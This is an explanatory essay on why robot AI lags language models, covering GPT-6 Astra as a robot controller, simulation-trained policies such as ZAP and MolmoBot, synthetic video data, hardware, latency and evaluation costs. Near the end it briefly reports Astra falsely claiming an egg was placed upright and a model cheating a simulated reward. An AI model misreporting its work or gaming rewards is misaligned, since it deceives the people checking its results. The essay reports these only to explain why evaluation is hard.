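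A model can also use practice to write a complete controller. Zhang and colleagues had Astra program two simulated hands to play the piano. After 33 attempts at a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Astra scored 0.902 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes wrong and missing notes, compared with 0.886 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program also scored 0.903 on a C major scale that it had not practised, but 0.556 on a D major scale, which needs black keys.

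### Where did the ability come from?

Astra may reason well enough to work out movements it has never seen. It may have learned enough about objects and space from ordinary text and images to control a robot. Or OpenAI may have trained it on robot recordings or 3D simulations without saying so.

General reasoning probably doesn't fully explain Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists nearly equal scores on a broad index of AI ability, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol, and Sol is better on two coding tests. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiment, Astra solved 15 tasks and Sol solved one. Astra has a much larger lead on some tests that resemble robot control. It scores 92.7% at locating items on a computer screen, compared with Sol's 76.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires learning the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scores 99.9%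 with a modified setup, compared with Sol's 7.8%. So Astra probably sees positions more exactly than Sol, learns new environments faster, or both.

A modest improvement of this kind could look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds 1% of the time. At 75% per step, it succeeds 24% of the time. These are close to the scores of GPT-5.5 and Astra. Berman and colleagues saw steady progress in reaching and gripping well before models could complete many tasks, which fits this account.

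If Astra relies on knowledge from text and images, that would explain the pattern of its failures. It is good at navigation, sorting and following instructions, which people often describe in words and pictures, but bad at turning objects between its fingers and walking, which people rarely describe in words and almost never as joint angles. The tasks it is bad at also require fast, continuous control, so the same pattern could come from a slow model using a crude set of commands.

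The developers have disclosed too little to rule out the use of robot data in training. In its launch post, OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not say what data went into them. It also reports a score of 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, so it was at least measuring 3D skills. Anthropic has said more, but about earlier models. Ilie and colleagues wrote that the progress in Project Fetch came from general scaling, not from "a concerted effort to improve the robotics capabilities of our models". Berman and colleagues described a general-purpose chat model "with no robotics training". Neither statement covers Claude Fable 5.2 or rules out robot material in ordinary pretraining data.

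In a November 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues treat it as an open question whether Astra or Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, had robot data in its general training or extra training for robotics. Memorized benchmark answers are a smaller concern because the RoboDojo paper came out in July 2026, about two months before Astra, though Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra had been exposed to related material.

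### A better general model with the same robot data

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra in the same harness raised success on RoboDojo about 25-fold. If neither model was trained on robot data, the strict form of prediction 2, that a better general model helps little, is wrong for tasks that mainly require understanding what to do. The prediction is more accurate for precise work, where success rose only from 0% to 4%.

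Galbot's hybrid is a useful second test because π0.5 had the same robot training with or without Astra supervising it. Adding Astra raised success on the ten RoboDojo tasks from 16% to 48%, although the 16% comes from published results, not the same trials. The older models that Berman and colleagues tested made a trained policy worse on familiar tasks. The benchmarks and policies differ, but the comparison suggests that a better general model can improve a robot's performance without more demonstrations.

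Both results depend on Astra having had little robot data. If OpenAI included a large amount, the comparison did not hold robot data constant, and Astra's success would partly confirm that robots needed more of that data. Even if OpenAI included none, Astra may have learned more from ordinary images than GPT-5.5 did, which would fit the looser form of the knowledge hypothesis. Separating these possibilities would require repeating the comparison with models whose full training data is public.

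## Can simulation and synthetic data replace real robot experience?

OpenAI may have trained Astra partly in 3D simulations, which would be one way around the shortage of robot recordings. A simulator can run thousands of attempts at once and log every movement without damaging a robot. But a policy trained in simulation may not be able to control a real robot.

### How a policy learns in a simulator

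A robot simulator is a program that stores the shape, mass and position of every object in a scene. Many times a second, it calculates the forces from motors, gravity and contact, moves the objects accordingly, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. A policy can learn in a simulator by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, a planning program that has the exact position of every object works out a successful movement, and the policy learns to produce the same movement from camera images. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task itself and the simulator scores each attempt.

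Policies trained this way often do worse on a real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, traces this simulation-to-reality gap to differences in physics, sensing, motors and system design. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means changing the simulator's settings from one attempt to the next. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[success(π, ξ)]

where ξ is a list of settings such as friction, mass and lighting, and E is the average over the range of values that the engineers chose. Suppose nobody has measured the friction between a gripper and a cardboard box, but the coefficient is probably between 0.3 and 0.9. A policy trained only at 0.6 may squeeze just hard enough for 0.6 and drop a slippery box. A policy trained on the whole range has to squeeze harder, or respond when the box slips. Varying the lighting similarly stops a policy from relying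 on a particular shadow.

Training in simulation works well for walking. According to *VIRAL* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, varying a few settings such as terrain and mass, along with careful reward design, produces robust walking, but nobody has found an equally good method for manipulation. A walking robot has feet of known shape and can often correct a bad step with the next one, while a hand has to deal with objects of any shape. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic bumps, which are very hard to measure.

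Simulators leave much of this out. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, explains that most simulators treat objects as rigid, simplify their surfaces and approximate friction to limit computation. They also idealize motors, so the same command can produce a different force on the real robot. Randomizing the friction coefficient does not correct for deformation that the simulator doesn't calculate.

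For solid objects, training on enough simulated data can still produce a policy that works fairly well on real robots. The research institute Ai2, in *MolmoB0T* (2026), generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with varied lighting, textures, friction, inertia and camera positions. Its policy, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials without training on any real robot data. π0.5, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%. Part of that lead came from MolmoBot's better design, since a policy with the design of the older π0 reached only 46.5% after training on Ai2's simulated data. The test also favoured MolmoBot, because most of its training was on picking and placing.

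More simulated demonstrations improved MolmoBot's grasping, but more kinds of objects helped mainly in simulation, and more rooms made little difference. Ai2 suggests that the pretrained vision-language model could already handle unfamiliar scenes. Doors were harder. A version trained to open them grasped the handle in 4 of 9 real trials and opened the door in 2, though hardware faults caused some of the failures. Ai2 did not attempt soft objects or tasks with a lot of contact, which its simulator could not reproduce accurately.

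### The Zero-real Agent Policy

In October 2026 the company Luma AI used simulation to teach a language model the part of robot control it lacked. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen 3.6 27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion weights, and connected it to a two-armed robot. The model named the objects it needed to locate, received their positions in metres, and replied with a target position and angle for each gripper. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests of Astra, the model had no ready-made grasping command, and ordinary software moved the arms.

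Before training, the model completed only 8.3% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, although its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes. It had trouble with movement, and only 36% of its motion commands were correct. Another 32% were physically impossible, 15% attempted the right action at the wrong position or angle, and 16% were pointless, such as making a carrying motion with an empty gripper. When it tried to pick up a box of butter, it closed the gripper's fingertips 0.6 cm above the box.

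Pikus and colleagues then built 40 simple simulated tasks, such as lifting, placing, stacking and turning objects. None of these tasks appear in RoboLab-120. Training had four steps.

1. The model practised with a short round of reinforcement learning, and the team saved its successful attempts.
2. For tasks that it never completed, a search program returned the simulator to a promising point in a failed attempt and had the model try again from there.
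3. The team fine-tuned the original model on about 3,900 of these successes, which raised its RoboLab-120 score to 58.3%. An earlier set of 455 successes had raised it to only 17.2%.
4. A much longer round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%.

The reinforcement learning compares eight attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ and the average of the eight is r̄, its advantage is

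Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training raises the probability of the choices made in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those made in attempts with a negative one. The finished model is called the Zero-real Agent Policy (ZAP).

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on RoboLab-120 (simulated) | 8.3% | 74.0% |
| Success on real tasks | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| Correct motion commands | 36% | 85% |
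| Success when both versions located the same objects | 9.0% | 73.6% |

The two versions chose the same objects, destination and order in more than 90% of scenes, so training barely changed the model's understanding of the tasks. A robot policy called MolmoAct2 had the opposite weakness. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three trials, but failed in all three trials that asked it to put the cube behind the bowl.

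ZAP's real-world score comes from ten RoboLab-120 tasks that the team recreated on a real robot and ran three times each. The score is higher than the simulated one, probably because these ten tasks were easier than the full set, since the untrained model also did better on them. With the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the real tasks and 72.2% on the simulated ones. Each real task took Astra 397 seconds and cost $4.87, compared with 146 seconds and $0.29 for ZAP. ZAP did not learn from Astra's attempts, so it reached similar results independently.

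ZAP also succeeded in 55.9% of RoboLab-120 trials on a simulated one-armed robot it had never practised on, compared with 51.0% for the best trained policy on the public leaderboard. On the real two-armed robot, ZAP lowered a test tube into a rack, passed the tube from one arm to the other and played a checkmating move, all without practising those tasks. These are single episodes, so they show that ZAP can do these tasks but not how reliably.

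### What the harness and the rewards contributed

ZAP had more help with perception than Astra did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. SAM 3.1, a segmentation model from Meta, marked the pixels belonging to each object ZAP named. Software combined these with distances from depth cameras to calculate each object's position, height and orientation. The untrained model had the same help, so this does not explain the improvement from 8.3% to 74.0%.

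But ZAP might not have learned as much, or transferred as well, without the harness. A position written as three numbers looks the same whether the banana is real or simulated, so the harness removes much of the visual difference before the model receives its input. Astra scored only 36.7% on the real tasks with a different harness. Pikus and colleagues did not train a version without the segmentation model or the depth cameras, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

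They also designed the rewards by hand. In a pick-and-place task, the model earned partial credit for approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it and carrying it towards the goal, up to a total of 0.9. Completing the task earned 5.0, minus a small penalty for taking too many turns. If the reward were only pass or fail, eight failed attempts would all have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The partial credit therefore gave the model a person's knowledge of how to break the task into steps. Pikus and colleagues did not compare different reward values either.

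The training used some information about the real robot, though no recordings from it. The team matched the simulated cameras and arm movements to the real ones. That takes far less work than recording thousands of demonstrations, but someone has to repeat it for each new robot.

### Multiplying demonstrations and generating new ones

Another way to get more data is to generate variations of a few real demonstrations. MimicGen, a 2023 system, adapts human demonstrations to new arrangements of the objects. If a person has shown a robot how to pick up a mug, MimicGen can shift the same reach to suit a mug 10 cm further left. The policy can then train on many mug positions, but the way of grasping the mug still comes from the person.

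Video models can also generate movements that nobody demonstrated. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video model on recordings of a robot, then gave it a photograph and an instruction such as "pour water". The model generated a video of the robot doing the task. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimated the robot's movements between successive frames, and the researchers trained a robot policy on the videos and estimated movements.

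Jang and colleagues added generated videos to a small number of real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task. Average success rose from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheap SO-100 arm. The tasks included folding towels and wiping up liquid, which are hard to simulate. The team also trained a policy on generated videos of 14 behaviours missing from the robot recordings, such as ironing a shirt. It scored 43.2%, with partial credit on some tasks, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained only on real picking and placing. The video model had probably learned what ironing looks like from internet video, but it still needed 2,884 real recordings to learn how this robot moves.

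Generated videos can also be physically wrong. *RoboDream* (2026) warns that they may distort the robot's body or the way its joints move. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to catch such errors. They reconstructed a real scene from a few photographs, fine-tuned a video model on simulated attempts, and generated new videos from realistic starting images. They then estimated the robot's movements from each video, replayed them in the simulator, and kept only those that completed the task. In one case, the video showed a successful grasp, but the replay showed that the gripper had been in the wrong place.

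Researchers trained π0.5 on different kinds of data and tested it on seven real-world tasks, including pressing a button and slicing a sausage. These are the average results across the seven tasks.

| Training data for each task | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated demonstrations | 9% | not tested |
| 50 real demonstrations | 64% | 16% |
| 50 checked synthetic demonstrations | 55% | 49% |
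| 50 checked synthetic and a few real demonstrations | 66% | not tested |

Synthetic data can improve a real robot's performance, and adding a few real demonstrations makes it about as good as 50 real ones. Its advantage in unfamiliar conditions is less impressive than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues varied the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in the synthetic data, while the real demonstrations had little variety. The poor result for plain simulation doesn't contradict MolmoBot's success, since it used only 50 demonstrations, compared with MolmoBot's 1.7 million.

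It is unclear how much adding more synthetic data would help. In DreamGen's simulated tests, success kept rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of generated videos. On the two real tasks where Jiang and colleagues tried larger amounts, success levelled off at around 150 demonstrations.

### Can a model learn from data that it made itself?

The earlier limit on synthetic data, I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M), is a case of the data-processing inequality. It applies whenever the examples S depend on the world W only through the model M. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that no later processing, even random processing, can add information about the source.

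A simulator avoids this limit because its information does not come from the model. Programmers put in the laws of motion, the shapes of objects and the dimensions of the robot. Replaying a video in a simulator also adds information, because the result depends on these laws. If C is the result of the check, then

I(W; S, C) = I(W; S) + I(W; C | S)

The last term is what the check adds. For a pass or fail with probability p of passing, it cannot exceed

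H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success-or-failure result gives an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, about 0.41 bits at the untrained Qwen model's rate of 8.3%, and none if every attempt fails. This lack of information led Pikus and colleagues to give partial credit. The information is also about the simulated world, so it helps a real robot only where the simulation matches reality.

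In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time on average when every synthetic demonstration had passed the check, 42% when a fifth had not, and 24% when half had not. The experiment does not show whether success fell because the bad demonstrations did harm or because there were fewer good ones.

Even without new information, practice can help a learner use what it already has. The data-processing inequality assumes unlimited computing power. A learner with that much power could deduce the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, but a real learner has to work to find it. Finzi and colleagues measure the patterns that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, a quantity they call epiplexity.

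An experiment demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A simple rule updates each cell according to its own state and its neighbours', and a language model had to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produced regular patterns that the model learned almost at once. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the model made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture, and the model kept improving with more training. All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced much for the model to learn.

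Synthetic practice therefore has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes the same point about language models that train on their own output. This may partly explain why ZAP gained so much more from the larger set of successes, which included more of the harder tasks.

### AlphaZero, where the rules contain everything

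The clearest example of learning from self-made data is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games. For each position, its neural network outputs p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising. This search produces improved move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides to the end, the rules determine the result z, and training reduces

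(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second term, summed over the possible moves, pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large, and c sets the strength of this penalty. A better network improves the next search, which then produces better training data for the network.

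AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own during training.

Like AlphaGo Zero's success in Go, this shows that a shortage of human examples need not limit ability when the rules are complete. But AlphaZero learned inefficiently. It played 44 million games, which would take about 84 years at one game a minute without stopping. This was practical because its simulated chessboard was exactly like a real one. A robot that learned as slowly would need either 84 years of one-minute attempts or a simulator accurate enough for the task.

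### When does success in simulation count against a data bottleneck?

ZAP and MolmoBot both did well on real robots without using real robot recordings. This is strong evidence that a shortage of such recordings isn't the bottleneck, at least for picking up and placing solid objects. If the bottleneck is knowledge, their success shows that people can supply part of the missing knowledge as equations, object shapes and measurements of the robot. This agrees with prediction 4, that synthetic data helps only as far as it carries information from outside the model.

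Success would count against the knowledge hypothesis if, with little or no real practice, a policy could also handle something its simulator got wrong or left out. The closest example is ZAP's single attempt at drawing an X on a whiteboard. Its training tasks included no drawing, yet it kept the marker on the board without pressing hard enough to dislodge it. A proper test would be to give cloth, cables and sponges to a policy trained only on rigid objects and count the real attempts it needed to handle them.

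The amount of simulated practice matters as well. ZAP used only 40 tasks, but each batch of its main training used 640 attempts. At ZAP's real-world speed of 146 seconds a task, a single batch would take one robot about 26 hours. Simulation made the attempts easier to collect but didn't reduce the number the learner needed.

The learner still matters when the simulated data stays the same. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of real trials and the version with π0's design in 46.5%, although both learned from Ai2's simulated demonstrations. This favours the algorithm hypothesis, but the two policies started from different vision-language models, so differences in prior knowledge may explain some of the gap.

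## What besides missing data could explain why robots lag?

Robot policies improve with more data, but this does not prove that missing data is why robots lag so far behind language models. Robots also have clumsy hands, must act in real time and can break things. Any of these could hold them back even with plentiful data. If so, the lag would be weak evidence that knowledge limits AI.

Some of these alternatives are confounders, meaning factors that affect both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For example, weak robot hands may make demonstrations hard to record and also cause robots to drop things. Robots would then have little data and little skill, even if the lack of data did not cause the lack of skill.

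### Weak hands and little sense of touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were wasting money by training humanoid robots on video of people. Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks wrote that nobody had built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

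Brooks also thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from signals that people already knew how to record, store and replay. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, so a video of someone lighting a match leaves out most of what the fingers feel. This part of his argument supports the knowledge hypothesis, because it implies that robots lack knowledge that no existing recording contains.

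Brooks expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it does not build humanoids.

He cited 15 household challenges proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson as examples of what robots could not do. Physical Intelligence has since trained policies on these challenges, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and the policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. When the company started from an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, the resulting policies succeeded at none of the tasks. If both versions ran on the same robots, as seems likely, the hardware was good enough for about half of the attempts, and the difference in success came from the robot pretraining.

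Hardware differences between robots can also cause failures. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy that inserted a pipe 93% of the time on one robot succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials on another of the same model. A second policy, trained mostly on handheld recordings, succeeded in 3 of 10 after 50 extra demonstrations on the new robot. Either the two robots differed physically in a way that affected the task, or the policy had learned details specific to one robot and could not adjust to the other.

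### Having a person operate the same robot

Researchers can check whether the hardware is the limit by having a person do the task by teleoperation. If the person succeeds, the arm and gripper are good enough, and the policy must be failing for some other reason.

*RoboDojo* (2026), the July paper that introduced the benchmark, includes this comparison for both real and simulated robots. *Teleopit* (2026) includes the same comparison for a humanoid putting a bottle in a box. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) tests a harder skill, turning an object in a robot's fingers.

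| Task | Person operating the robot | Best policy tested |
|---|---|---|
| 18 real RoboDojo tasks | 100% | 12.8% |
| 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks | 76.0% | 8.8% |
| Putting a bottle in a box | 96% | 95% |
| Turning an object in the hand | 34% | 89% |

RoboDojo's real-robot tasks are strong evidence that hardware isn't why robots lag. Human operators controlling ordinary robot arms capped a pen, plugged in a charger and hung up mugs every time, while none of the ten policies ever managed any of these tasks. In simulation, the best systems have since reached 42% to 65%, so much of the July gap has closed without any improvement to the simulated robots.

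The bottle task fits this too. With the robot fixed, 96 demonstrations were enough for one policy to succeed in 18 of 20 trials and another in 19. But this was a single easy task, tested under the same conditions as the demonstrations.

The comparison probably favors people unfairly. RoboDojo's operators each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the data that the policies learned from. A benchmark built from teleoperated recordings is also likely to leave out tasks that nobody could do by teleoperation. And people may see the scene better than the policy does, so a stricter comparison would show operators only the images from the policy's cameras.

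If a person controlling the robot fails at a task, however, the hardware may still be capable of it. Operators turned a ping-pong ball in the robot's fingers in only 10% of trials because they kept dropping it, while a learned skill succeeded in 83%. The controls limited the operators more than the robot's fingers did.

Teleoperation can also show how much of a robot's slowness comes from its hardware. In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a robot arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A teleoperator took 10.5 seconds per item. The two best policies took about 77 seconds, with each lost item counted as 240 seconds. Arkhangelskiy gives the normal human pace as about 2.7 seconds. If that means working by hand, teleoperation made the job about four times slower, and replacing the operator with a policy made it another seven times slower. The slowdown from teleoperation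 can be much smaller. In *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025), an expert operator took 28% longer than a person doing a simple tabletop task directly.

### Slow models in a world that does not wait

A chatbot can take a minute to answer without making its answer worse, but a robot that takes a minute to notice it is falling will already be on the floor. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* shows how large the problem can be. In Galbot's longest walking test, 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

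250 × 39.86 s ≈ 9,965 s ≈ 2 hours 46 minutes

Astra would have had to answer within 0.12 seconds (30 ÷ 250) to keep up with the robot, so it was about 330 times too slow. A trained motion planner needed about 0.08 seconds. Galbot could run the test only by pausing the simulated physics while Astra computed.

The pause also rules out response time as an explanation for the result, because Astra had as long as it needed for every decision and still didn't reach the goal. Researchers could measure the effect of response time on other tasks by running each policy twice in the same simulation, once with pauses and once without, since any difference in success would be due to the delay.

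Speed limits push designers towards small models because a computer has to read every weight the model uses each time it produces a token. At two bytes per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes. A chip that reads a terabyte a second can read them all in 6 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. On the same chip, a model that uses 500 billion weights would take a second per token, and it might write hundreds of tokens before the robot moves.

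Two of the policies Arkhangelskiy tested have about 3 billion weights, and another has 450 million. Smaller models tend to gain less from pretraining, as Hernandez and colleagues found with Python. A robot may therefore lack knowledge its developers could have given it, because a model large enough to hold that knowledge would be too slow.

Designers have partial solutions to the slowness of large models. Many policies produce about a second of movement at a time, so they need to run less often. Others combine a large, slow model with a small, fast one. Zhang and colleagues mention Figure's Helix, in which a slow vision-language model guides a policy that runs 200 times a second. Pikus and colleagues found that their 27-billion-weight model took 6.2 seconds per turn, compared with Astra's 19.0, with equal success on their real tasks. At that speed, a robot can handle blocks on a table but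 can't catch a ball.

### The same model in two harnesses

Pikus and colleagues also measured how much a language model's score depends on its harness by giving Astra the same ten real tasks in two harnesses. Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 trials in their own harness and 11 of 30 in one from Robocurve, a start-up that tests robot models. The difference is too large to be chance.

The harness that Pikus and colleagues built gave object positions in the same coordinates that Astra used to command the arms, so Astra could copy a position directly into a movement command. After each movement, the harness reported whether the arm had arrived, how far off it was and what had gone wrong. The researchers changed the whole harness at once, so they could not determine which parts mattered most. In earlier versions, they found that ready-made grasping commands helped with the objects the commands were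 designed for but hindered Astra with others.

The choice of harness can change whether a model appears better than a trained robot policy. MolmoAct2, a trained policy, succeeded in 10 of 30 trials on these tasks. Astra did no better than MolmoAct2 in the Robocurve result, but almost three times as well in the other. A good harness is not enough by itself, since the untrained Qwen model succeeded in just 5 of 30 trials with the better one.

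The effect also appears outside robotics. Astra achieved its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a modified harness. With the standard one, it scored 62.7%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*.

A low score may mean that the model lacked physical knowledge, or that it could not see well enough or express the movement it had chosen. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from the failures they observed which of these was the cause. Testing several models in several harnesses would help distinguish them. If every model improves by about the same amount in a better harness, the old harness was probably keeping them all from using ability they already had. If only some improve, the better harness is providing something that the others cannot use.

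### Small errors over many steps

A robot can be good at every part of a job and still rarely finish it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps do not affect one another, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For a job with 20 steps:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Small differences in reliability at each step can become large differences over a whole job. In a job of about 20 steps, a robot that is 95% reliable at each step finishes about one time in three, while one that is 99.9% reliable almost always finishes. RoboDojo's results suggest a similar effect. The best policy in July earned 26 points out of 100 for progress on long tasks but completed only 15% of them.

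The formula doesn't account for recovery from failures. If the 95% robot notices each failure and can retry once, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and its chance of finishing the job rises to 95%. Language models can often retry because a program that crashes can be run again, but a robot that drops a glass cannot. Moving something slightly out of place may also make the next step harder, in which case the formula overestimates the robot's chance of finishing.

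An experimenter could find out how much of the lag comes from compounding by testing the robot on each step separately, starting with everything correctly in place. If the success rates for the steps multiply to roughly the rate for the whole job, small independent errors explain the failure. If the robot does much worse on the whole job than that product, its mistakes are leaving it in situations it does not know how to handle.

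### Self-driving cars had the data

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they had good enough hardware and plenty of data, the two things people usually blame robots' slow progress on lacking. A person can drive the same car safely, so the steering and brakes are adequate. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2020 its successor, Waymo, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 800,000 hours, or 80 times as much data as Physical Intelligence used to train π0. Unlike video of hands, the driving data included the steering and braking commands that went with the pictures.

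Even so, Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a human driver until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. In September 2025, Brooks wrote that people had come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis, but this had taken about 16 years.

Part of the delay in self-driving cars came from the level of safety required. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same rate, its chance of driving m miles without one would be about e^(−m/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 300 million miles. So a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years to cover that distance, and the company might have to start again after a major change to the software.

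Deployment is therefore a poor measure of capability. *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, an opinion piece by a software executive in Automation World, gives a similar example from surgery. Researchers used about 20 hours of video to train a da Vinci surgical robot to suture tissue on its own, but surgeons still control every da Vinci used on patients.

A defender of the knowledge hypothesis can reply that self-driving cars did lack the kind of data that mattered. Twenty million miles of driving contain a huge number of ordinary lane changes but only about 20 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles. This reply is reasonable and fits the earlier evidence that repetition adds little knowledge. If it is right, hours of recording are a poor measure of whether a domain is short of data.

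### Slow tests and missing answers

Progress also depends on how quickly researchers can tell whether a new idea works. A programmer can test a coding model on thousands of problems overnight. Testing a robot means putting the objects back after every attempt and stopping the arm before it damages something.

Arkhangelskiy calculates that reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials, each with one run per policy. If each run takes two minutes, including the reset, one comparison on one kind of object takes 40 to 100 hours of robot time. Yet in 13 robotics papers he surveyed, the usual number of trials was 10 to 20, and none reported confidence intervals. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate from about 30% to 70%. Results also depend on the setup, and changing which side the camera and bin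 were on altered one policy's completion rate by 22 points.

Researchers are therefore likely to keep some changes that do nothing and discard some that help. Better statistics would reduce the problem. When Arkhangelskiy compared all the times policies took to finish, not just whether they met a deadline, he could tell apart the policies in two of the three closest pairs with 25 to 30 trials per object.

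Mathematics and programming also have the advantage that a proof checker or a set of tests can mark a model's answers automatically, so the model can make millions of attempts and learn from those that pass. For a real robot, somebody usually has to decide what counts as success and how to detect it. In one of Galbot's tests, Astra reported that it had placed an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. A person had to review about 40% of Arkhangelskiy's recordings, even though the task was only moving items between bins. Even in simulation, Pikus and colleagues had to require the finished state to last at least half a second to stop the model from earning the reward by cheating.

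Researchers could test how much automatic checking matters by removing it from a domain that has it. They could train two copies of a coding model on the same problems and solutions, but let only one learn from test results. If the other fell far behind, automatic checking would explain part of the difference between programming and robotics. The opposite experiment, giving a real robot the ability to check its own work and reset the scene, would be more useful but much harder to set up.

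### Money and computing power

Robotics has also had less money. Automation World reports that Skild AI, one of the best-funded companies building general-purpose robot software, has raised about $1.4 billion, while OpenAI announced a single funding round of $40 billion in 2025.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the difference in computing power is that training takes about six operations per weight per token. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens. A robot policy with 3 billion weights, trained once on 10,000 hours of video at ten frames a second and 300 tokens a frame, would process about 108 billion tokens.

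Llama 2: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Robot policy: 6 × 3 billion × 108 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

Training the language model takes over 400 times as much computation as training the policy. This is only a rough estimate because it leaves out the pretraining of the policy's vision-language model and any repeated passes through the data. The gap arises because the language model has 23 times as many weights and trains on 19 times as many tokens. A lack of data therefore also reduces how much computation a developer can usefully apply.

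However, computing power does not explain all the benefit of more data, because Zhao and colleagues' model improved with more data even when they kept computation the same.

### When hardware is the reason for scarce data

Defenders of the knowledge hypothesis can accept much of this and still say that data is the main problem, because several of the rival explanations also explain why there is so little data. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), none of the existing teleoperation systems could reliably complete three tasks that included installing a light bulb and using a hammer. Without a better system, nobody could have recorded useful demonstrations of those tasks. In *TouchBridge* (2026), each teleoperated demonstration took 81.7 seconds, seven times as long as recording a person doing the task. Unreliable robots and low investment also reduce the data, because companies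 put fewer robots to work.

Subtracting the effect of hardware can also remove part of the effect of data. Suppose robots score 60 points lower than they would with ideal hands and unlimited data. Weak hands directly cause 15 points of that gap, and missing data causes the other 45. Of those 45 points, 25 arise only because weak hands made the data difficult to record. If engineers built ideal hands and waited for the new recordings, the gap would fall by 40 points, to 20. Missing data caused three quarters of the original gap, but crediting the whole improvement to hardware would make hardware seem responsible for two thirds of the gap.

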